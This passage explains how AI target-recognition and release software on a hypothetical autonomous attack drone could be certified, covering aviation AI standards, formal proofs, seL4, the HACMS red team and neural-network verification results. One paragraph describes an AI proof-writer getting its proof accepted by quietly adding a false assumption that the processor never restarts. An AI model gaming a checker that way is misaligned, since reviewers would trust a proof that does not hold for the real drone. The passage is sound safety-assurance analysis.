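Both standards assume that people designed the software in steps that other people can follow. Image-recognition software breaks this assumption. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by a joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee of aviation engineers, humans can't directly understand the design of a learned model, and its low-level design can't be traced directly to what the system is supposed to do.

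The drone's recognition software might consist of a few hundred lines of ordinary code and 20 million numbers adjusted during training. An engineer can trace the code, which multiplies and adds, to a requirement to do that arithmetic correctly, but cannot trace any line of it or any of the numbers to the requirement not to attack ambulances.

Structural coverage also loses most of its value, because the same lines of code run for nearly every image. One photograph of a tank may exercise almost all of them, so the developer could report nearly full coverage after testing a single image. The code analysis required for index 1 has a similar problem, because reading the code carefully would reveal very little about which vehicles the drone will attack.

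SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an earlier gap analysis by the same committee, set out to explain why developers can't reliably use the existing standards for AI. The committee has been working on a new standard since 2019.

### What aviation offers instead

The new standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, focuses less on code and more on data, training and measured performance. Its draft treats the learned model and the data processing around it as one unit with its own requirements and evidence, while ordinary standards still apply to the rest of the system. Safety depends largely on whether the measured error stays below an agreed threshold, so the usual limits of statistical testing apply.

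The first edition will be narrow. As of August 2025, the draft covered only models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it excluded any function above level C. The drone's recognition software would probably meet the first condition. But a mistake in the release function can kill, which would put that function well above level C on any reasonable translation of the civil scale. The committee therefore considers its method too new for functions this dangerous, even in an industry with long experience of certification.

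SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot on ED-324 and hoped to publish it in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target date of December 31. Supporting reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027.

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, is developing guidance and rules in parallel. Under its approach, applicants state the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represents those conditions, and test whether the model performs well on new data and withstands disturbances. A concept paper from March 2024 covers AI that assists people or works with them. The version EASA (2026) proposed on June 3 adds systems that operate with little or no human intervention. EASA gave the public ten weeks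 to comment, and the document remains a proposal.

EASA also published detailed draft specifications in November 2025. A second proposal, expected in 2026, would apply them to particular parts of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. So Europe has usable guidance but no finished set of rules for certifying learned software.

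AMLAS, a method published by the University of York in 2021, sets out six stages for building an assurance case for a learned component. For the drone, developers would first decide which safety requirements the recognition software has to meet, and then make them measurable, for example by setting a maximum error rate for civilian trucks in rain. Next they would justify their choice of training and test images and record how they trained the model. They would then test it on images that the training team had never seen, and finally show that it works inside the drone and that the drone can handle its errors.

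A safety case built with AMLAS suits learned software better than line-by-line tracing, because each claim can rest on whatever evidence is relevant to it. Like any safety case, it can be wrong, for instance because the images were poorly chosen. AMLAS is voluntary guidance, so an authority still has to decide whether the case is good enough.

None of this civil work binds weapons developers. The EU's AI Act and aviation safety law both exclude military systems, so a defence ministry that wanted developers to use these methods would have to write them into its contracts.

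### How many autonomous systems go through certification

The best-known figure comes from *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025), which found that 24% of the systems surveyed had gone through a certification process. Respondents answered the survey between April and June 2019, before most of the guidance for autonomous systems existed.

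Only 41 people answered this question, so the figure represents about ten systems. They were volunteers, and even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly range from 14% to 39%. Of all survey respondents, 40% worked in the space industry and 13% in the military. The sample also included projects that used model-based software engineering (generating or checking software from models), whether or not they were autonomous. Some respondents worked in research, where certification may never have been the aim.

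Respondents also used "certification" loosely. The standards they named were NASA's, a security configuration guide and a company's internal standard, so the 24% doesn't mean that a quarter of the systems had passed anything like DO-178C. Machine learning accounted for only 12% of the autonomous components. Conventional rule-based software, which is easier to certify, was much more common.

Perhaps more informatively, 56% of 32 respondents said they had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions, 22% said they hadn't, and the rest said the question didn't apply. These 2019 answers show that certification was far from routine in this group, but not how common it is among autonomous weapons in 2026. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey but haven't yet published new results.

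### When the certified version is out of date

A certificate covers a particular version of the software on particular hardware. In wartime that version may last only weeks, because the enemy changes its jamming or camouflage and developers update the software in response. If the hypothetical drones got new software every three weeks, they would go through 52 versions during the three-year validity period in the Coons–Reed bill.

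For ordinary code, developers start with a change impact analysis, using the traceability links to find the requirements, code and tests that a change affects. They then rerun those tests and older ones that check whether the change broke something else. This regression testing can be quick. If a programmer fixes the fault that resets the drone's timer when the voltage drops, developers might find 40 tests to rerun, and most of the remaining evidence stays valid.

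Changes made by retraining are not confined to one part of the software. When developers add 5,000 pictures of newly camouflaged trucks, retraining may change all 20 million numbers in the model, including those that helped it recognize ambulances, which puts every earlier test result in doubt.

Developers can run the old and new versions on the same test images, but they need to compare the results image by image, because a lower error total can hide new errors. Suppose the old version mistakes 200 of 20,000 civilian vehicles for targets and the new one mistakes 150. If the old version got 60 of those 150 right, and most of those 60 are white vans, the update has introduced a new danger for anyone who drives a white van. The test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers who see the results of each round will gradually tune the software to the test images. An independent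 tester should therefore keep some images secret and replace them regularly.

Live trials are harder to repeat. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 sorties without a failure, so testing 17 versions a year would take about 51,000. Replaying recorded flights through the new software is much faster and would catch many regressions. But a recording can't show what happens after the new software makes a different choice, such as turning towards another vehicle and seeing it from an angle that the original flight never captured.

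### Approving changes in advance

Regulators can avoid restarting certification after each change by approving a range of changes along with the original product. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this for medical devices. Under a 2022 law, it can approve a plan that describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

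A plan for the drones could allow retraining on new pictures of the same class of vehicle. Each update would have to make no more errors on the secret test images than the approved version, with separate limits for ambulances, buses and other protected vehicles. A new target class, a new type of landscape or any change to the timer would go back to the officials for review. The plan would also define which changes make a weapon "substantially" different, and so require a new review under the directive.

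Such limits work best if the developer keeps the changing parts separate from the stable ones. The timer and area limit could run on their own processor, with their own memory, so that a new recognition model can't corrupt them. The evidence for them would then remain valid through dozens of updates, as long as the inputs and connections stay the same. The recognition software would still need fresh evidence after each update.

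A plan for the drones also has to allow for urgent repairs because, unlike medical devices, they face an enemy who is trying to defeat the latest version. If the drones are mistakenly attacking white vans, waiting three months for a complete set of trials is not the safe choice. The commander can stop using them until the repair is ready, and the plan should specify when he must do so.

### Monitoring and continuous assurance

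Evidence can also become outdated when the software stays the same. New civilian trucks may appear on the roads, or troops may start launching the drones at dusk. EASA therefore wants authorities to ask how an operator will detect declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behavior after deployment.

Under MIL-STD-882E, the program office must maintain its record of hazards throughout the weapon's life and consider changes in software, users and missions. If it discovers a new hazard or a higher risk, the responsible official must decide again whether to accept the risk. A software update doesn't trigger a new decision by itself, so if an update introduces a hazard that nobody notices, the old acceptance remains in place.

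Research on continuous assurance aims to connect these pieces, so that software automatically flags the affected evidence when the weapon or its surroundings change. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework built around a machine-readable assurance case. Each claim in the case is linked to its evidence and to an estimate of the cost of reproducing that evidence. During operation, monitors check the assumptions behind the claims. If a sensor behaves unexpectedly, or confidence in a claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the system reopens the claim for review.

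After an update, the developers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They would then decide whether each uncertain claim needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review, starting with the claims that matter most for safety or take the least effort to check. This would improve on current practice. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that updating safety cases is mostly manual, expensive and error-prone, and that analyses of changes tend to be too pessimistic.

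Only the part of the framework that applies before deployment has been built so far. The example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one. When the results from one of the two verification tools change, a plug-in rewrites the corresponding part of the assurance case. The other tool's results are still linked by hand.

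The robot's rules are much like the drone's timer and area limit, because engineers can write them down exactly and a computer can recheck them after each update. Automation would help less with the recognition software. It could flag the claim about civilian trucks in rain as out of date within seconds of retraining, but someone would still have to collect new pictures of such trucks and fly the drones.

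## Mathematical proof of control software

When a rule is as exact as the hypothetical drone's 30-minute limit, engineers can supplement test flights with a proof that the control software obeys it. The proof also covers sequences of events that no tester would think to try.

### How engineers find a proof or a counterexample

Formal verification starts with the specification, which engineers write in a formal language so that each statement has only one meaning. Temporal logic, a common choice, adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The engineers then build a model of the system's possible states and the events that move it between them. They also state their assumptions, such as that the clock is accurate. Finally, they look for either a proof that the model satisfies the specification or a counterexample, a sequence of events that violates it.

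Model checking automates this last step. The simplest model checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible event and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. If it reaches a forbidden state, it prints the path that led there. The difficulty, as in testing a swarm, is the huge number of states.

In theorem proving, a person constructs a proof with a computer's help, and the computer checks every step. The proof can cover an unlimited number of states because it treats them in general terms instead of one by one, but constructing it takes much more skill and time.

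Both methods have benefited from faster solvers, the programs that handle the underlying logic. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes an experiment that ran the competition-winning solvers from 2002 to 2011 on the same 2011 computer. The best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds. The paper also reports that engineers at Amazon adopted model checking because events that seem one in a million happen every second in a system as large as theirs. Rare events are a similar but smaller problem for a large drone fleet.

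### Proving a rule about weapon release

Suppose the drone's release software has four modes. It starts in safe mode. In armed mode the drone may attack, in released mode it has committed to an attack, and in aborted mode it has abandoned its mission and is flying home. The model also has two variables, V and X, that record what has happened so far. Both start as false. V becomes true when the software accepts a valid authorization from the commander, which the crew loads before launch. X becomes true when the drone aborts.

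| Event | Mode before | Mode after | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software accepts a valid authorization | Safe | Armed | V becomes true |
| The recognition software reports a target | Armed | Released | No change |
| The 30 minutes run out, or the drone leaves its area | Safe or armed | Aborted | X becomes true |

In any other mode, these events have no effect. The specification is that whenever the mode is released, V is true and X is false, meaning that the drone attacks only with a valid authorization and never after an abort.

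A proof by induction shows that a statement is true at the start and that no event can make it false. Applied directly to the specification, this fails. A target report takes the drone from armed to released, so the engineers need to know that V is true and X is false in armed mode, and the specification covers only released mode. They need a stronger statement, called an invariant, that also covers the earlier modes. This one works:

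1. If the mode is armed or released, V is true.
2. If X is true, the mode is aborted.

At the start, the mode is safe and X is false, so both parts hold. We then assume that both parts hold at some moment and consider what each event does.

- An authorization changes the mode from safe to armed and makes V true, so part 1 holds. Because the mode was safe, part 2 implies that X was false. The event doesn't change X, so part 2 still holds.
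- A target report changes the mode from armed to released. Part 1 implies that V was already true, and part 2 that X was false. The event changes neither, so both parts still hold.
- An abort changes the mode to aborted and makes X true, which is what part 2 requires. Part 1 doesn't apply to aborted mode.

Both parts therefore hold in every state the drone can reach, however long it flies and in whatever order the events occur. This proves the specification, because in released mode V is true by part 1, and X is false by part 2 since the mode isn't aborted.

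A model checker would get the same result by listing states. Four modes and two true-or-false records allow 16 combinations. The drone can reach only five of them, and none of those five violates the specification.

### When an assumption is wrong

The model has no event for a restart, so it represents only a processor that runs without interruption. But low battery voltage can reboot the invented drone's processor and reset the timer. The drone could abort at minute 30, reboot a minute later while still inside the area, start again in safe mode, accept the stored authorization a second time and attack a truck at minute 33.

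The proof correctly establishes that if the processor never restarts, the drone never attacks after an abort, but it does not apply to a drone whose processor does restart.

If the engineers add the restart to the model as a fourth event, part 2 of the invariant fails, because X can now be true in safe mode. A model checker would print the counterexample: abort, restart, authorization, target report. One fix is to record the abort in memory that survives a power cut and have the software check that record whenever it starts. The proof then works again under the weaker assumption that the drone saves the record before the power fails.

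The proof also makes two assumptions that are easy to overlook. It assumes that the recognition software's target reports are correct and that only the listed events can change the mode. If the camera software runs on the same processor, a fault in it might overwrite the memory that stores the mode. An operating system can prevent this by keeping programs out of each other's memory, but then the engineers need a reason to trust the operating system.

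### The seL4 kernel

The kernel, the core of an operating system, has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program. seL4 is a small kernel from Australia, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe what they believe was the first proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. Functional correctness means that the C code does only what the specification allows.

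The team proved this in two steps. An abstract specification describes what the kernel does, and a more detailed one describes how it does it. The first proof shows that the detailed specification implements the abstract one, and the second shows that the C code implements the detailed one. Under the stated assumptions, the kernel therefore never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop and can't be subverted by malformed input from other programs.

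The proof ran to 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and nine went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The seL4 team estimated that a similar new kernel would take eight person-years including the proof, about twice as much as ordinary development with no assurance. In the first of the two proof steps, 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants, which are like the two-part statement about the drone but much more complicated. The team proved more than 150 of them.

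Verification also found 144 defects in the kernel's C code. Student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another type of processor had found 16 others before verification started in earnest. Many of the 144 were simple typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but they could often crash the kernel or open a security hole.

In 2009, the team assumed that the compiler (which translates C into machine code), the assembly code and the hardware were correct, and left about 1,200 lines of start-up code out of the proof. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later work that extended the proof to the machine code and the kernel's access rules. As a result, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article about seL4 and its use in aircraft, a program can't modify any data that the access rules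 don't allow it to modify. The drone's release software needs this guarantee against a faulty camera program, but the guarantee depends on the developers setting the access rules correctly. The proof still depends on the hardware being correct, and it doesn't rule out leaks of information through the timing of operations.

Experience with CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, suggests that the remaining faults tend to lie outside what the proof covers. Fisher and colleagues describe how researchers used randomly generated programs to find 325 bugs in various C compilers. The bugs in CompCert were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the researchers found no errors in CompCert of the kind they found in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested.

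For a drone whose software changes every few weeks, the effort needed to update a proof may matter more than the effort needed to write the first one. Klein and colleagues found that for small, local changes to seL4, the extra proof work was roughly proportional to the size of the change. One new function took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. But a change to the way programs reply to messages, which affected less than 5% of the code, broke many invariants and took about a person-year to verify again. A developer on a three-week schedule could therefore keep a proof up to date only if most updates left the proven code alone or made minor changes to it.

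### Two aircraft and a red team

A correct kernel alone doesn't make an aircraft secure. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program to find out whether formal methods could protect real vehicles from hackers. The program worked on a commercial quadcopter; Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots; and two ground vehicles, which CSIRO's *Starting 2017 off strong* (2017) identifies as a small Army robot and a heavy transport truck. DARPA hired a red team to attack the vehicles before and after the program's changes. The results for the aircraft come from Fisher and colleagues and from the article on seL4.

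| Trial | What the red team had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original aircraft | Six weeks with the aircraft, their documentation and source code | It took over the quadcopter in flight, and could have crashed the Little Bird or sent it anywhere |
| Rebuilt quadcopter | Six weeks and the same documents and code, but only wireless attacks | It found no way in |
| Both aircraft, second phase | The same, plus full control of the unproven Linux software on board | It could wreck the camera application but couldn't disrupt the flight |
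| Little Bird in flight, 2017 | Malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick | It compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely |

The engineers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, in a new language that prevents common memory errors. They proved that the software is free of such errors, that it discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that every valid message the aircraft receives eventually reaches the motor controller. A jammer can still stop messages from arriving. When the red team first tested the rebuilt quadcopter, it had only about 80% of the original's ability to follow a route by satellite navigation.

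In the second phase, seL4 divided the communications computer into two compartments, one for the critical software and one for Linux and the camera application. This let the engineers keep ordinary software on board without proving anything about it. The Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

The engineers also needed to reason about the whole aircraft, which was too large to verify in one piece. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes how they gave each component a contract stating what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. A model checker then tried to prove that the contracts together imply the required property of the whole system, and gave a counterexample if they didn't. On the Little Bird, the engineers used this method to check that a ground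 station can't give commands beyond its level of authority, for example by changing the route when it may only operate the camera. They still had to show by other means, such as separate proofs or tests, that each component keeps its contract.

### What HACMS left unproven

Most of the software on these vehicles had no proof. The Little Bird's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system that the team couldn't replace because of the computer's hardware. The team accepted this because the computer running seL4 separated the flight computer from the outside world. The team also hadn't verified most of the tool that assembled the final software. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the tools did not yet provide an overall proof of system security.

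The evidence for these aircraft therefore combines proofs about some parts, an engineering argument about how the parts fit together, and the red team's failure to break in. Six weeks without a successful attack is much weaker evidence than a proof, but it is still impressive because the red team had found serious weaknesses in every original vehicle in the same time. Fisher and colleagues are not neutral, since their paper comes partly from DARPA, which paid for the work.

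Cofer and colleagues assumed that every command from an authorized user is legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. This assumption is reasonable for a program about hacking, because the designers can't know in advance what a military user may need to do. But it also means that an authenticated order to attack a hospital would satisfy the security requirements.

In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), Cofer explains that the Little Bird's camera can lock on to a point on the ground and guide the helicopter in circles around it. In the last phase, the engineers added a verified limit on where the helicopter could fly, which malicious camera software could not override. Inside that zone, a compromised camera could presumably still send the helicopter to the wrong place, and on an armed drone this could lead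 to an attack on the wrong vehicle.

### DARPA's later programs and military use

HACMS researchers worked with several military programs, including ones for small ground robots, satellites and networked weapon systems, to see where else their methods might help. Each study produced a report, and some also applied the methods to part of the system. According to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the success of HACMS led Congress to use the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act to tell the Pentagon to study the program's methods and tools.

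DARPA has continued this line of research. Its Cyber Assured Systems Engineering program developed tools for designing security into a system from the start. PROVERS, which it announced in 2023, aims to make proof tools usable by engineers who aren't specialists. That would reduce the need for formal methods experts, who have long been scarce. A 2006 estimate put their number worldwide below 5,000.

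A third program, Assured Autonomy, dealt with systems that contain learned software. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe one of its test cases, an underwater robot that follows pipes and cables. Researchers verified aspects of the neural network that interprets the robot's sonar images and of the control system around it. Environmental uncertainties, such as currents and poor visibility, remained an open problem.

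UNSW's *Trustworthy Systems* lists a secure communication device based on seL4, AltaCrypt, that several defence forces use. This is the developers' own account, and the device is not a weapon. Whether any fielded weapon has mathematically proven release software is harder to establish, because militaries seldom publish how they checked a weapon's code. HACMS studied networked weapons, but that does not show that one has been fielded with proven software.

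### What the recent surveys found

Research on robots relies much more on model checking than on theorem proving, the method used to verify seL4. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 181 relevant papers from 2007 to 2024, selected from 20,764 search results. Of these, 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving. Most of the papers (117) described the robot as a set of states and transitions, as in the weapon-release example. Only 31 studied a robot with a learned component, although the number was rising.

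These figures cover published research and don't show which methods manufacturers use. The search terms named model checking and theorem proving, which may have favored them over other methods, and the search reached two large databases only indirectly. Still, the difference between 130 and 18 is probably too large to be explained by how the search was done. It also makes sense because model checking is automatic and a robot's high-level decisions often fit into a manageable number of states.

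The report by Farrell and colleagues is based on a 2024 workshop and shares two authors with the survey, so the two aren't independent. The report concludes that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". The participants knew many methods that work on parts of a system, but they had no general way to combine a proof about one component, a simulation of another and a field trial of the whole into one level of confidence. They also warned that a change in the system's surroundings can invalidate earlier results.

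Several of the report's 11 case studies used model checking or proof, but the one with a military setting, a French Army challenge in which soldiers work with robots, relied on physical experiments and simulation. In another, researchers verified software that lets a spacecraft grasp debris. They wrote 20 requirements and checked them with proofs and by monitoring the software as it ran. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation caused problems on the physical hardware, the same kind of gap as the missing restart in the drone's model.

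### Whether AI makes proof cheaper

AI systems can now write formal proofs, and this is an unusually good use for them because the proof checker rejects any proof that contains a mistake, so nobody has to trust the AI. An AI system could search for invariants, which took much of the work on seL4, and repair a proof after each software update. The effort figures from 2009 are therefore a poor guide to what a new project would require.

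It is uncertain how much labor AI would save in verifying software. An AI system's success rate on mathematical theorems doesn't measure this, because verifying software also involves writing the specification, modeling the hardware and maintaining the proof for years. Better evidence would be a comparison of the total working hours needed to verify a complete program of seL4's size with AI and a similar program without it.

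Verification might be affordable for a large fleet even at the old figures. If a person-year costs $250,000, the eight person-years that Klein and colleagues estimated for a new verified kernel come to $2 million, or $200 for each of the 10,000 drones. The developer wouldn't need a new kernel, because seL4 is freely available. The drone's release logic is also far smaller than a kernel.

People would still have to read the specification and the assumptions. An AI system that can't prove the rule about aborts might succeed after adding the assumption that the processor never restarts. The checker would accept this proof because it is correct under that assumption, and only someone who knows that a drop in the drone's battery voltage can restart the processor would see the problem.

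## Mathematical proof applied to target recognition

The proof about weapon release depends on the assumption that the drone's recognition software reports targets correctly. In the hypothetical fleet, that software is a neural network, a very long formula with 20 million numbers adjusted during training. Once training stops, the formula is fixed, and engineers can prove statements about it as they can about other code. It is much harder to find a provable statement that would show a reviewer whether the drone attacks the right vehicles.

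### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often try to prove about image classifiers is local robustness. To a computer, an image x is a list of brightness values. The network is locally robust at x, for a chosen distance ε, if it gives the same classification to every image x′ in which no value differs from x by more than ε:

if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, then class(x′) = class(x).

The expression on the left is the largest difference in any single value. Researchers care about this property because changes too slight for a person to notice can make a network change its answer. Testing can't rule out such changes. A color picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value may stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255, there are up to 3^3072 pictures to try, a number with 1,466 digits.

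Interval bounds can cover all of them at once. Suppose a camera has only two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂, and a tiny network computes a score for "civilian vehicle":

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5.

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The drone holds its fire if the score y is at least 0.55. For an image with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, the score is 0.8. To find how much small changes to the image can change the score, we replace each input with a range and apply the formula to those ranges.

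| Quantity | Changes of up to 0.1 | Changes of up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 |
| y | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.2 |

With changes of up to 0.1, the score never falls below 0.6, so the drone holds its fire for every image in the range. With changes of up to 0.2, the score can fall to 0.5 (when x₁ is 0.3 and x₂ is 0.4), and the property fails. The largest change for which the property holds is 0.125.

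In this example the bounds are exact, but often they are too loose. For instance, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it doesn't track that both terms come from the same x. This looseness builds up over many layers, so a failed interval proof may mean that a real counterexample exists or only that the method is too crude. Better tools bound each value with an expression in the inputs instead of two fixed numbers. With these tools, both terms in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) would be x, and they would cancel.

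### Exact answers and why they are hard to get

A ReLU is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, giving 0. Once a solver has fixed the state of every ReLU, the whole network is linear, and standard software can check whether any permitted input breaks the rule. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

Branch-and-bound avoids checking most of these combinations. The tool first computes bounds for all permitted inputs together. If those bounds are inconclusive, it picks a ReLU that could be active or inactive and computes tighter bounds for each case separately. It discards every case that satisfies the rule and keeps splitting the rest until no cases remain, it finds a counterexample or time runs out. In the two-pixel example with changes of up to 0.2, one split is enough. If the ReLU is inactive, the score is exactly 0.5, so the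 solver only has to find inputs that make it inactive.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete in general. They showed how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a network verification problem, so a method that was fast on every network would also be fast on every instance of 3-SAT. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This is a worst-case result, and practical cases can be much easier. Their solver, also called Reluplex, often had to check the active and inactive cases separately for only about 10% of the ReLUs, after which the states of the rest were determined.

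### ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tried the solver on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had explored replacing a two-gigabyte table of advice with 45 small networks that needed less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and either recommends a weak or strong turn to one side or indicates no conflict. An earlier version of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation can't rule out a bad recommendation between the simulated points.

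Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never report "no conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It proved another rule for 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing, and timed out on the other four. It also found an input on which one network's advice contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. A further rule failed on 35 networks, but their behavior turned out to be acceptable, so the mistake was in the specification.

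These collision-avoidance rules are much more useful than local robustness because they cover a whole range of real encounters without starting from a particular example. The inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn" as a set of inequalities. A drone's camera does not provide inputs of this kind.

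### The 2026 competition

Proof tools have become much faster since 2017, when some of the ACAS Xu problems took days to solve. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools run on the same problems, using cloud computers of equal cost. Three of them solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

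The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. In the main part of the competition it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. That figure is weak evidence about cameras, because almost a third of the problems concerned networks that classify sentences and have about 4,000 parameters. The entrants also voted on which sets of problems to include, though the designers of several image sets had removed the easy cases. The table gives the winner's results on ACAS Xu and on five image sets that test whether limited changes to a picture can alter the network's answer. Some of the time limits in the table are averages.

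| Problems | Trained numbers | Input | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 measurements | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photos, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 32 × 32 pixels | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photos, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 64 × 64 pixels | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | 32 × 32 pixels | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
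| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 224 × 224 pixels | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A problem counts as solved if the tool finds either a proof or a counterexample. The winner solved 80% of the traffic-sign problems, all by finding counterexamples. The VGG-16 result shows that a large network isn't necessarily too large for these tools, since VGG-16 has seven times as many trained parameters as the imaginary drone's network. But some of the VGG-16 problems allowed only a single pixel to change.

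The tools can also be wrong. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. No other tool found a counterexample, but the problems' designers had already removed the images for which an attack could easily find one. They warn that these problems may not expose faulty tools. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition. The competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate checker could confirm, though its organizers want this eventually.

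A proof may also fail to hold when the network runs on a real chip, because many verification tools model its calculations with exact numbers, whereas computers round them. Ladner and colleagues note that a borderline answer can depend on the software and hardware used. If engineers compress the network to fit on a cheap drone, they need a new proof for the compressed version.

Labor is becoming less of an obstacle. Two people had an AI coding agent write Vibecheck, the second-place tool, over two months, and the organizers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

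### How far this is from a drone's camera

Militaries seldom publish which models their drones use. The widely used YOLO detectors, which find objects in an image and draw boxes around them, commonly take images of 640 × 640 pixels. The competition included a YOLO detector with a much smaller core that took images of 52 × 52 pixels, which have about 150 times fewer pixels. The winner proved 66 of the detector's 72 properties, with an average time limit of five minutes per property.

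A set of problems from the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace had the competition's largest inputs, with 1.2 million values each, about as many as a color image of 640 × 640 pixels. The tools found counterexamples for all six problems in the set and proved none of the properties. *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on recognizing objects in sonar images, describes formal verification of full-sized detectors as infeasible in most cases. The researchers attacked their networks instead, which can reveal weaknesses but can't prove their absence. The 2026 results don't overturn the paper's judgment about full-sized detectors.

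The property the tools proved about the small YOLO detector would also be of limited use on a weapon. It guarantees that at least one box still identifies the same object after the image changes slightly, but the detector could still draw a second box around an ambulance and label it a tank.

The position of a box also matters if the drone steers by it. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, developed interval bounds for the overlap between the predicted box and the correct one. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box of 10 × 10 pixels is two pixels too far to the left, the shared area is 80 pixels, the total is 120 and the overlap is 0.67. The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits and on runways seen from a landing aircraft. Runways are a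 much easier case than trucks under camouflage nets, because they don't move and aren't disguised.

These proofs also hold only for tiny changes. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movement, with examples such as a shift of 0.01 millimeters and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A drone flying at 20 meters per second travels 0.01 millimeters in half a microsecond.

Training networks to be easier to verify makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list networks trained this way to sort small photos into ten classes. For changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, one network classified 84% of the test photos correctly and was both correct and provably robust on 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures were about 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photos correctly, so a military that insisted on provable robustness might get a drone that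 makes more mistakes.

Each proof also covers only the neighborhood of one image. A drone capturing 30 images per second would collect 54,000 in 30 minutes. At 100 seconds per proof, checking them all would take about two months on a machine much more powerful than the drone's computer. Developers would instead verify a set of test images in advance and report how many passed. Although each of those results is proven, applying them to the images the drone will capture requires statistical inference.

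### Nobody can write down what a civilian looks like

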